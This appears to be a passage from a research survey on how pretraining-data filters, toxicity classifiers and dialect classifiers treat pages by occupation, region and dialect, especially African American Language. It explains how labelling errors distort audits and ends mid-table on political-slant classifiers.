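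### Occupations and religious roles

FastText gave high scores to pages by people who described themselves in religious terms. Its highest-scoring tenth included 17 per cent of all individuals' pages, but 32 per cent of those by people who called themselves Christian, 31 per cent each for Catholics and missionaries, and 29 per cent for youth pastors. The figure for atheists was 28 per cent, so a preference for religious belief is an unlikely explanation. People who write about their beliefs may write more continuous prose. Length does not fully explain the high scores, since pages on religious topics scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than equally long pages about art.

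Other language identifiers gave different results. CLD2 removed 10 per cent of pages by people who called themselves disciples, twice the rate for individuals overall. Langdetect kept 96 per cent of pages by people who called themselves witches, the highest rate for any role, compared with 92 per cent for individuals overall.

The Gopher rules filtered visual occupations most heavily, removing 42 per cent of pages by jewellery designers and 40 per cent of those by photo retouchers, compared with 16 per cent for counsellors. On fastText, lighting designers were the most heavily filtered role, with 19 per cent of their pages in the lowest tenth, against 8 per cent for individuals overall. Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered topics such as fashion and online shopping and found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Rejecting such pages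 is correct for a rule that requires running text, but it leaves the corpus with less text from these occupations.

Pages by people in the same role can do badly on one filter and well on another. The copy of GPT-3's quality filter placed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages in its lowest tenth, while CLD2 kept 99 per cent of all their pages. Developers apply several filters in sequence, but the study ran each separately, so it doesn't show how much text each group would lose in a full pipeline.

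Occupational status had a small effect. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations had better perplexity scores (a correlation of 0.22), as did pages by people in better-paid ones (0.21). The Gopher rules also removed fewer pages from better-paid occupations, but the language identifiers showed no significant relationship with pay or prestige. These correlations account for less than 5 per cent of the differences between occupations. The pay and prestige figures are American, although the websites come from many countries.

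### Organisations and national wealth

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages scored higher than organisations', although they had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals', and fastText's highest-scoring tenth included 8 per cent of organisations' pages and 17 per cent of individuals'.

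Individuals' sites did better than organisations' sites partly because organisations run most of the online shops and product catalogues. Their pages also tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and to contain fewer of Gopher's eight common words. But individuals' sites also did better among sites on the same topic. On perplexity, they scored significantly higher in 94 per cent of topics. The exception was a classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its good examples, where individuals' sites scored significantly higher in only 32 per cent of topics.

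The researchers also tested whether filters favour richer countries, and found no significant relationship between a country's gross domestic product and its average filter scores. Three filters at first showed weak correlations, but these disappeared when the researchers excluded China, which has a very large economy and was often the most heavily filtered country.

This result is weak evidence about poverty, because the study used each country's total GDP instead of GDP per person. India's total GDP is larger than Canada's, although the average Indian is far poorer. A test using GDP per person could give a different result.

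### Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English

*AboutMe* records where a site's creator is from, not which variety of English the page uses. A page from India may use the same variety of English as a page from London, and may score low because it also contains Hindi. To find out whether filters penalise Indian English itself, researchers would need Indian English texts that match other English texts in topic and length.

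No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English, either for language identifiers on written text or for educational filters such as FineWeb-Edu's. *CommonLID* has 27,461 lines of English but doesn't distinguish between varieties. It includes only two lines of Nigerian Pidgin, which is a separate language from Nigerian English.

The closest result for Indian English comes from speech. *Anuvani-LID* (2026) presents a system for identifying Indian languages from recordings, which labelled 40 per cent of utterances in Indian-accented English as an Indian language. Accent probably explains much of this, and it would not affect a text filter.

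The evidence on Singaporean English comes from chat messages and finished models. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) tried fastText and other tools on informal messages that mix languages, as is common in Southeast Asia. It found the tools too inaccurate for labelling individual words and used a large language model instead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that rewriting test questions in Singaporean English lowered models' scores more than rewriting them in any other dialect tested. A filter might have similar difficulty with the grammar, but neither study tested page filtering.

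The evidence is better for British English, whose conventions are also common in India and Nigeria. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared matching texts with American and British forms. The British forms were harder to predict for all ten language models they tested. Perplexity measures this difficulty, so a perplexity filter could disadvantage British spelling.

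British spelling probably has little effect on perplexity. On Wikipedia, American spellings are about 2.7 times as common as their British equivalents in the pairs that Nayeem and Rafiei counted. If a language model's probabilities match that ratio, using one British spelling in a 50-word text raises its perplexity from 200 to about 204. This fits the *AboutMe* regressions, in which British pages scored no worse on perplexity than American ones.

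Researchers now have some of the material for a direct test. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) uses 601 Indian, 261 Singaporean, 89 Nigerian and 539 American texts to study how language models erase regional expressions. Researchers could run the same texts through a filter, but the Nigerian sample is small. If a filter removed 10 per cent of those 89 texts, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

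*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger resource, which uses web addresses to assign a region to 7.9 billion of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn that these labels do not establish where an author lives. Researchers could use the labels to compare FineWeb-Edu's scores between regions, but they would need people to grade some of the pages to separate scoring errors from true differences in quality. The labels can't be used to measure what FineWeb's language identifier removed, because those pages are no longer in the corpus.

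## African American Language in quality, toxicity and language filters

Researchers have tested filters on African American Language (AAL) much more than on the Englishes of India, Nigeria or Singapore. AAL's habitual *be*, as in "He be driving", marks an action as regular rather than happening now. Speakers can also leave out a linking form of *to be* (the zero copula), as in "He at home". Not all African Americans use AAL, and some people from other groups do. *Data Caricatures*, the main study of AAL in pretraining data, compares it with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with white Americans and often found on Wikipedia.

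### Toxicity classifiers trained on tweets

Early evidence of errors on AAL came from toxicity classifiers, which estimate whether a text is hateful, abusive or offensive. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent, although AAL speakers understand the second sentence as harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gave this example and looked for the cause in training data. The researchers trained a classifier on 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, holding some back for testing. A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.

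| | AAL | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Non-offensive tweets labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets labelled "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on AAL tweets, yet it called almost half of the non-offensive ones offensive. The way the dataset was built explains both results. Its creators searched Twitter for words on a list of hate-speech terms, and crowdworkers labelled 77 per cent of the tweets offensive. The label was especially common among AAL tweets (it had a 0.42 correlation with the estimated probability of AAL), so a classifier that treated AAL as a sign of offensiveness would usually agree with the labels but misclassify harmless AAL tweets.

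A classifier trained on a second dataset wrongly labelled 26.0 per cent of AAL tweets abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent of white-aligned ones. The true error rates for AAL may be higher, because crowdworkers called fewer AAL tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them about the dialect.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, including the one in the table. They then ran the classifiers on other tweets, some by users whose vocabulary was typical of Black neighbourhoods and some by users whose vocabulary was typical of white ones. The gap between the two groups was largest for the classifier trained on the dataset in the table. It flagged 22.2 per cent of the Black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, and 8.4 per cent of the white-aligned ones.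 Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in toxicity between the two groups of tweets.

Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets containing a form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually, the same classifier labelled 58 per cent of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared with 65 per cent of the white-aligned ones. This word and *bitch* are more common in the Black-aligned tweets, and the classifier flagged nearly every tweet that contained either. But by the paper's figures, such tweets account for at most a quarter of the overall gap, so the rest must come from other differences in wording or content.

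### The C4 blocklist

Some developers have removed offensive text from pretraining corpora using only a list of words. The list used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4's developers discarded every page that contained any word on the list, which reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without its blocklist and labelled each document with the most likely of four dialect categories. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of African American Language (AAL) documents and 32 per cent of Hispanic-aligned English documents, but 6.2 per cent of white-aligned English documents and 7.2 per cent of the rest. *Data Caricatures* later counted 447,032 AAL documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 per cent.

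The blocklist discards only pages that contain a listed word, but it is poor at identifying offensive pages. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the discarded documents by vocabulary and found that only 31 per cent belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. They recommend that developers not use blocklists to filter web text.

These removal rates of 42 and 6.2 per cent don't show how often the blocklist was wrong about each dialect. Measuring that would require people to read the discarded documents in each dialect and decide which were offensive. Part of the gap may also be circular. The dialect classifier, which Sap and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues had also used, learned from tweets which words are typical of neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. If some of the words it associates with AAL are also on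 the blocklist, a page containing them is more likely both to be labelled AAL and to be removed. Davidson and colleagues raised the same concern about their own results.

### Newer toxicity models

More recent toxicity models still give AAL higher toxicity scores, even when it contains no swear words. Detoxify, an open-source model, gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76. A version designed to reduce bias gave them 0.02 and 0.53. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports these examples, along with a study that counted expressions from a dictionary of AAL in tweets, YouTube captions and interviews. Texts with more of these expressions generally got higher toxicity scores, even after controlling for grammar and types of vocabulary, though the effect was weaker in the interviews.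 In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that Detoxify's original model, also published as toxic-bert, scored AAL text 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English.

Texts by different people may differ in content as well as dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, held the content fixed by having a language model rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five dialects. One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4 per cent of the same prompts in AAL. It also caught more of the harmful prompts in AAL (88.1 per cent, against 71.6 per cent), so rewriting a prompt in AAL had much the same effect as lowering the filter's cutoff.

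OpenAI's moderation tool, by contrast, caught a smaller share of the harmful prompts in AAL (26.9 per cent) than in standard English (30.0 per cent). Some toxicity filters may therefore let through more of the abuse written in AAL, so a developer can't assume that every filter removes too much AAL.

Kim and colleagues also gave the filters standard English with random typing errors, adding enough errors to change the text, by a numerical measure, as much as the dialect had. These errors did not reproduce the effect of dialect, so unfamiliar spelling in general can't explain it. The gap went away when Kim and colleagues retrained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect. The study's main weakness is its AAL. One rewritten prompt has light "comin' through da window" of a "plain lil' bedroom", and real AAL speakers might never describe a photograph that way.

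The errors also appear in related tasks. *SpanEmo*, an emotion classifier, had a false positive rate of 25 per cent on texts with few AAL features and 60 per cent on texts with many, according to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025). *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how language models moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Results varied greatly between systems, and the errors affected Black users most.

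Large language models may rate toxicity more consistently across dialects. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three of them rate statements that a program had converted into ten English dialects. Accuracy on the dialects differed from accuracy on standard English by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average. But across all the languages in the study, the models matched human ratings only about half the time. Accuracy can also be similar for two dialects when a model flags too many harmless statements in one and misses too many toxic statements in the other.

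Most of these models moderate posts or prompts. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) instead tested four filters for pretraining data, including the C4 blocklist and the toxicity classifier used for Dolma. Two annotators read a sample of web sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences for which the filters gave different results, so the figure for ordinary flagged text could be lower. It also contained only sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and the study did not compare dialects.

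### How much AAL the corpora contain

*Data Caricatures* measured how much AAL appears in 12 open pretraining corpora. The researchers ran the tweet-trained dialect classifier over all or a large sample of each corpus and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. The table gives most of the results.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
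| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figure for RedPajama-v2 is rough. Its margin of error is 0.09 percentage points, and the paper's count of 684,099 AAL documents in a sample of 176 million gives 0.39 per cent. Either way, AAL is rare even in this corpus, which its developers filtered only lightly so that others could test their own filters.

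The paper correctly concludes that AAL is underrepresented compared with the US population, but this doesn't show how much AAL the filters removed. Many African Americans write web pages in WME, and people who speak AAL at home may seldom write it in public.

FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu allow a more direct comparison, because FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that the educational classifier kept. The share of AAL is about 30 times lower in FineWeb-Edu, so a page labelled AAL was about one-thirtieth as likely to pass the classifier as the average FineWeb page. Even a difference this large could be correct by the classifier's criteria if most of the AAL pages are song lyrics or celebrity gossip, which teach nothing on a school curriculum.

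Filtering also changes which kinds of AAL remain. *Data Caricatures* used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features in C4, and all of them were less frequent after the blocklist. Their order also changed, with the zero copula going from the most frequent feature to a much less prominent one. The researchers suggest that filtering may therefore affect some speakers more than others, such as Southern or working-class speakers. But the zero copula may simply be more common in lyrics and informal posts, where swearing is also common. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because the program labels a text's grammar without identifying its author.

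### The test of sixteen filters

*Data Caricatures* next tested whether filters score AAL lower than WME. The researchers took equal numbers of AAL and white-aligned English documents from RedPajama-v2, using only documents that the dialect classifier assigned to one of the two categories with a probability of at least 0.8. They ran 16 filters on both sets and put the scores on a common scale, where a higher score means a filter is more likely to keep a document.

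Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores. These included quality, toxicity and language filters. The language filters' results agree with earlier findings that language identifiers are more likely to mistake AAL for a foreign language. Some of the filters overlap, however, which makes the count less decisive. QuRating, which uses a language model to rate text on four criteria, appears to count as four filters, and several others are classifiers of the same type with slightly different reference texts.

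Two of the three exceptions were classifiers whose only good examples came from Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in WME. Training on Wikipedia does not always produce this result. Filters that combined it with books and web pages scored AAL lower, as did a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia. The two classifiers may have favoured documents labelled AAL for their subject matter rather than their dialect. Many of these documents contain the names of rappers, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, but nobody has tested this explanation.

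The test also measured only scores, so it doesn't show how many documents each filter would remove at a real cutoff. No one graded the documents for quality, so we can't tell how many of the low scores were wrong.

### Length, genre and the dialect label

The AAL documents were also shorter than the WME ones, averaging 510 against 785, and length affects many filters. In the *AboutMe* study, halving a page's length lowered its score on the fastText language identifier by 0.21 standard deviations. At that rate, the difference in length would lower the average AAL score by about 0.13 standard deviations even if fastText treated the two dialects identically. Other filters could instead give AAL documents an advantage, as the classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues trained on short instructions gave short documents higher scores.

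Genre is probably a bigger problem. The researchers ran the same filters on three collections of AAL: 11,787 passages of recorded conversation, 10,000 hip hop songs and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Length can't explain the second result, at least for filters that score longer text higher, because the tweets averaged about 20 words and the lyrics 441. The filters respond to another difference between tweets and songs, such as repetition or vocabulary.

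These large differences within AAL make the comparison with WME harder to interpret. In C4, about 12 per cent of the AAL documents share a run of eight tokens with a known hip hop lyric. The researchers could match only 5 per cent of documents to a category of website by their web addresses, and most of those came from entertainment sites. If the AAL sample from RedPajama-v2 has a similar make-up, the comparison is partly between songs or fan pages and ordinary articles. A fair test would compare AAL and WME within the same genre, such as lyrics or conversation, but *Data Caricatures* has no WME versions of the three collections.

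The dialect labels are also in doubt because human annotators found AAL features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts that the dialect classifier scored above 0.8. If the RedPajama-v2 sample is similar, most of its "AAL" documents contain no recognisable AAL, and their low scores may have causes other than dialect. The mislabelled documents could also hide a larger penalty on the documents that do contain AAL.

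Comparing the same content in both dialects would avoid most of these problems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) did this for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The models often scored the AAL version of a text below the WME version, and their agreement with human preferences was 4 per cent lower on AAL. Length and genre cannot easily explain a gap between two versions of the same text. The reward-model result makes it more plausible that quality filters also penalise AAL, but reward models are trained on human preferences between answers, while a filter such as FineWeb-Edu's is trained on grades for educational value. Running pretraining filters on matched texts would test this more directly.

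*Data Caricatures* suggests that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL more than the filters do. Most filters preferred natural conversation to lyrics and tweets, but transcripts of conversation are scarce online, so a fair filter would still have few to keep. The corpus figures support this view, since AAL makes up well under 1 per cent of documents even with hardly any filtering. Developers who wanted much more would have to collect it from elsewhere. Filters can still remove most of the little AAL there is, as comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu shows.

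### Text that misrepresents its supposed speakers

Keeping more documents labelled AAL would not necessarily give a model a better picture of the dialect. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics judged 1,054 of the C4 texts. They also rated the content of texts from the filtered version of C4 that seemed to be human writing with AAL features. They considered 28.9 per cent of these texts inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5 per cent likely to reinforce stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which texts were likely to reinforce stereotypes.

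Both rates were higher without the blocklist, so it removed some of the text its users wanted removed. It missed other offensive text because writers had respelled the listed words or replaced letters with asterisks. Switching the blocklist off would add about 166,000 documents labelled AAL to C4, and these would include more stereotypes as well as more harmless writing.

The annotators thought that 51 per cent of the texts with AAL features in filtered C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native AAL speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by humans. Others came from companies imitating AAL on social media, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". A developer who judged a filter only by how many AAL documents it kept would count such advertisements as successes.

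The ratings of appropriateness are harder to turn into a filtering rule. *Data Caricatures* assumes that text a model should not generate should also be kept out of its training data, but a model also learns to understand language from that data. Lyrics full of swearing may be inappropriate for a chatbot to write but still help it understand a user who quotes them. The paper also cites research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in WME. For those users, the main reason to include AAL in pretraining data would be to help the model understand what they write.

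## Errors in identifying dialect and community

Auditors must decide which texts are in African American Language (AAL) before they can measure whether a filter errs more on AAL than on other English. Few web pages are labeled by dialect, so auditors infer it from the wording, from what authors say about themselves, or from the place or publisher a text comes from. Each method puts some texts in the wrong group, which distorts the error rates auditors calculate.

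A dialect classifier labels texts, while census data and self-descriptions are about people, who may or may not use the dialect.

### A classifier built from tweets and census data

The AAL studies by Sap, Davidson, Dodge and their colleagues all used the same dialect classifier, as did *Data Caricatures*. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built it from 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it came from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets, and they call the result only a "rough proxy" for the author's likely demographics.

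The model has four word lists, one per demographic group, and each list gives every word a probability. It assumes that each word in a tweet comes from one of the lists. During training, the probability that word *w* in a tweet by user *u* came from list *k* is proportional to

p(w | k) × (n_k + 10π_uk),

where p(w | k) is the word's probability in list *k*, n_k is the number of other words in the tweet currently assigned to that list, and π_uk is the group's share of the population around the user. The neighbourhood therefore gives a starting guess, which the words can override. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still get a low AAL score.

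A text's score is the estimated share of its words that come from the African American list, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the text has an 80 per cent chance of being AAL.

The scores track the dialect in tweets. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAL, such as "sumn" for "something", 30 were at least as probable in the African American list as in the others. Habitual *be* was 12 times as common in tweets by users with high AAL scores as in tweets by users with high white-aligned scores. But the three grammatical constructions that Blodgett and colleagues counted were most common in tweets scoring 0.7 to 0.8 and became rarer above that. One possible reason is that tweets in the top band were shorter, averaging 7.1 words compared with 9.4 overall.

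### Checking the classifier on web pages

The classifier does much worse on web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, three AAL speakers read texts from C4 and confirmed fewer than half of those the classifier had flagged as AAL. They confirmed the smallest share among the texts it had scored highest.

| Classifier score | Documents in C4 | Texts with AAL features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
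| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The standard was lenient, since annotators were to count a text if any part of it had features or terms associated with AAL, even if these sounded unnatural. The top and bottom bands each had only about 100 annotated texts, so these percentages have margins of error of 8 to 10 points. Chance is still unlikely to explain a fall from 44.7 to 23.0 per cent.

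Researchers often use a cutoff of 0.8 to get a cleaner sample. Ghimire, for example, treated tweets above it as high-confidence AAL. In C4, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the classifier's precision from about 42 to 30 per cent and reduce the number of documents it selects with real AAL features from about 25,000 to about 300.

Many of the documents wrongly flagged as African American Language (AAL) were lists of search terms and artist names, such as Lil Wayne. Others were in different varieties of English or in creoles. One, in Hawaiian Creole, contains the words "An make us shame cuz we no mo husban", whose spellings resemble those of AAL. Many song lyrics do contain AAL grammar, as in "None of my cars ain't rented", so annotators can correctly confirm them as AAL even though lyrics don't represent AAL in general.

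A higher cutoff probably fails because ordinary writing in AAL includes many words that everyone uses, which lower its score, while a list of rappers may contain few such words. Blodgett and colleagues also left out tweets with links, several hashtags or the word "follow", because they wanted casual conversation, so the model saw little of the promotional text that is common on the web. Dunn (2019), in *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification*, similarly notes that corpus-based studies of dialect cover only the kinds of text in their corpus.

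AAL is also rarer on the web than it was on Twitter, where African Americans were over-represented in its early years, as *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes. When a dialect is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong labels than right ones.

Comparing texts on the same topic can help separate dialect from subject matter. *Splits! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale* (2025) compared demographic groups' use of AAL words in posts about hip hop and of Yiddish words in posts about Judaism. Even within that topic, Yiddish words distinguished Jewish users from others.

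### Classifiers of single grammatical features

Artist names should cause fewer errors in a program that detects grammatical features. CGEdit, which *Data Caricatures* used to count such features in C4, estimates whether a sentence contains each of 17 AAL features. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested CGEdit and two language models on 100 excerpts from interviews with AAL speakers. One linguist provided the reference labels, and no AAL speaker was available to check them. The table gives averages over five features.

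| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CGEdit | 78% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 74% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 49% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51% | 92% |

A prompt that stressed precision raised the figure for Gemini with reasoning to 85 per cent and barely changed its recall. Both models date from April 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Some features are much harder to detect than others. CGEdit found 11 of the 12 excerpts with habitual *be* and wrongly flagged one other excerpt. For the zero copula, which requires detecting a missing word, it found 21 of 30 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 70. The language models made similar mistakes, such as labelling "it was four of us" a zero copula.

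Precision would probably be far lower on web pages, where these features are rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents contain a zero copula and CGEdit's error rates stay the same. It would find 70 of them and wrongly flag about 1,130 others, for a precision of 6 per cent. Edited prose might produce fewer false positives than interviews, but the false positive rate would have to fall from 11 per cent to 0.7 per cent for half of the flagged documents to contain a zero copula.

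A single feature also can't identify a community. Speakers of Indian English, too, sometimes leave out forms of *to be*. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020), which describes how to detect 22 features of Indian English, notes that many of them occur in other dialects. An auditor could require several features at once, but would then miss writers who use few of the dialect's features.

### Self-descriptions and place names

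*AboutMe* avoids some of these problems because its labels don't come from the text being filtered. The model that found people's roles had a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 94 per cent on test sentences. However, the labels can cover only what people choose to mention. Lucy and colleagues did not try to extract race or gender, partly because "About" pages seldom state them. Self-descriptions can identify some Christians and feminists, but those who don't describe themselves that way end up in the comparison group.

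The study's software correctly read the country from places named on the page 91 per cent of the time, but when Lucy and colleagues checked 200 "About" pages, only 79.5 per cent of the sites with a country label came from that country or operated there. A travel blogger may name countries visited on holiday, and a company may list the places it ships to. Using the first country mentioned, instead of the most frequent one, lowered the 79.5 per cent figure to 65.2 per cent.

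These errors may be more common for some regions than others. Travel and tours is the most common topic among sites labelled Northern African, at 9 per cent. Lucy and colleagues suggest that such sites may be written for outsiders.

### County and publisher data

Some studies label texts with the average characteristics of an area, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they linked school newspapers to county election results. Such averages can be misleading about individuals, a problem known as the ecological fallacy. In this invented example, each county supplies texts by Republicans and Democrats in proportion to their share of its voters.

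| Filter's error rate | County X (70% Republican) | County Y (30% Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by Republicans | 20% | 8% |
| Texts by Democrats | 24% | 12% |
| All texts | 21.2% | 10.8% |

Within each county, the filter does worse on Democrats' writing than on Republicans'. But its error rate is almost twice as high in the Republican county, which makes it seem to do worse on Republicans' writing. Some other difference between the counties, such as how rural they are, must explain the higher rate there.

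Smaller areas reduce this risk but don't remove it, since even a census block group has hundreds of residents. Publisher labels have the same weakness, because one outlet can print opposing views.

### How wrong labels hide a gap

Suppose a dialect classifier flags a group of texts, but only 30 per cent of them truly belong to the dialect, as in C4 at a cutoff of 0.8. A quality filter errs on 40 per cent of the true members' texts and on 10 per cent of all others. The flagged group's apparent error rate is

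0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%.

The true gap between the dialect and other text is 30 percentage points, but the auditor sees a gap of only 9. In general,

observed gap = (p − q) × true gap,

where *p* is the share of true members in the flagged group and *q* is their share in the comparison group. A larger sample would not help. It would only make the auditor more certain of the 19 per cent.

An auditor who knows *p* can reverse the calculation to find the true members' error rate. If *q* is close to zero and *p* is 0.3, that rate is 10% + 9%/0.3 = 40%. The result depends heavily on *p*. It would be 30% with the highest share of confirmed texts in the C4 check (44.7%) and 49% with the lowest (23.0%).

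The calculation also assumes that the filter treats the wrongly flagged texts like any other text, which may be false if many of them are lists of search terms. A filter that erred on 23 per cent of the wrongly flagged texts and only 10 per cent of the true members' texts would also produce an apparent error rate of 19 per cent, even if it did not penalize the dialect. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the flagged texts and calculate the error rate for true members separately.

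### When the most recognisable texts fare worst

Even the texts that a dialect classifier identifies correctly may not be typical of the dialect. The spellings and words that make a text easy to recognise as AAL can also cause a filter to misjudge it. A large dictionary lacked 79 per cent of the words most typical of Blodgett and colleagues' African American list, compared with 58 per cent of those most typical of the white list.

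Blodgett and colleagues ran langid.py, a common language identifier, first on all tweets by users whose overall score was at least 0.8, and later on individual tweets that scored above 0.8. The table shows how many tweets langid.py classified as non-English. Nearly all of those they checked by hand were actually English.

| Selection | AAL | White-aligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets by high-scoring users | 13.2% | 7.6% | 5.6 points |
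| Only high-scoring tweets | 19.9% | 3.2% | 16.7 points |

The gap is three times as large among the most recognisable tweets. Part of the difference may have other causes, since the second set of tweets came from a later year and high-scoring AAL tweets tend to be shorter, which makes their language harder to identify. But the share classified as non-English also rose steadily with the AAL score within a single year.

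Other classifiers, such as the emotion classifier SpanEmo, show related patterns, but the direction of the error can depend on the label. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, the best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAL texts, but wrongly detected joy less often. In *AboutMe*, most filters that gave low scores to an occupation did not give higher scores to pages with more of that occupation's typical vocabulary, and sometimes gave them lower scores.

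An invented example shows how this can lead an auditor to overestimate the filter's error rate. Of 1,000 AAL texts, 200 use the dialect heavily and 800 lightly. The filter errs on 60 per cent of the heavy texts and 15 per cent of the light ones, so its true error rate on AAL is 24 per cent. The dialect classifier finds 160 of the heavy texts but only 80 of the light ones. The filter's error rate on these 240 texts is 45 per cent.

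If the classifier also wrongly flags 560 other texts, on which the filter errs 10 per cent of the time, the apparent error rate is 20.5 per cent. This happens to be close to the true 24 per cent because the wrongly flagged texts lower the estimate while the missed AAL texts raise it. Correcting only for the wrongly flagged texts would move the estimate to 45 per cent, further from the true rate. To estimate the rate correctly, the auditor also needs AAL texts that the classifier missed, either by having people read texts with low scores or by collecting writing from people already known to use the dialect.

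## Classifiers of political slant and where they fail

Slant classifiers can learn to recognise the newspapers, heroes and favourite subjects of each country's left and right instead of the position a text takes. Dialect classifiers make a similar error when they label a list of rappers as African American Language (AAL). A slant classifier with this flaw will do well on texts like those it was trained on and badly on texts by people who hold the same opinions but write in other places or about other things.

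### Where the labels come from

To train a slant classifier, a developer needs thousands of texts labelled left, centre or right. Paying people to read them is expensive, so many developers label each text by its source. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, collected 12 public datasets of American political text. Seven consist of news with ratings from AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of American media. In five of those seven, every article gets its publisher's rating. Politicians' tweets and passages from party platforms get the party's label, and podcast descriptions get the show's. For the last two datasets, GPT-4 wrote short statements for each side.

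A publisher's label often matches the slant of its individual political stories, but labelling by publisher also gives a slant to articles that have nothing to do with politics. Of the 34,737 articles in *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020), all rated individually by AllSides, only 3.1 per cent had a different label from their publisher. AllSides had picked these articles to show how each side covers political stories, whereas a crawl of the same publishers also brings in sport and entertainment. When Volf and Simko ran a detector of political text over one of the publisher-labelled datasets, it classed only a third of the articles as political. They read some of the rejected articles and confirmed that most were not about politics, though each had a left, centre or right label.

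Borrowed labels also go out of date and apply poorly in other countries. In *Detecting Extreme Ideologies in Shifting Landscapes*, Ram, Thomas and colleagues (2022) studied labels assigned to social media users based on the hashtags they post or the politicians they endorse. The hashtag #RoboDebt refers to an Australian affair and means nothing in American politics. Endorsing Mitt Romney marked a user as right-wing in 2012, but the American right has changed since.

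### Recognising the publisher

Most developers then train an existing language model further on the labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning. The model will use any difference that predicts the label, including a publisher's house style. Baly and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, after deleting the names of authors and publishers from the articles. They ran the test twice on the same 1,200 articles, once with other articles from the same 12 publishers in the training data and once without.

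| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, publishers seen in training | 79.8% |
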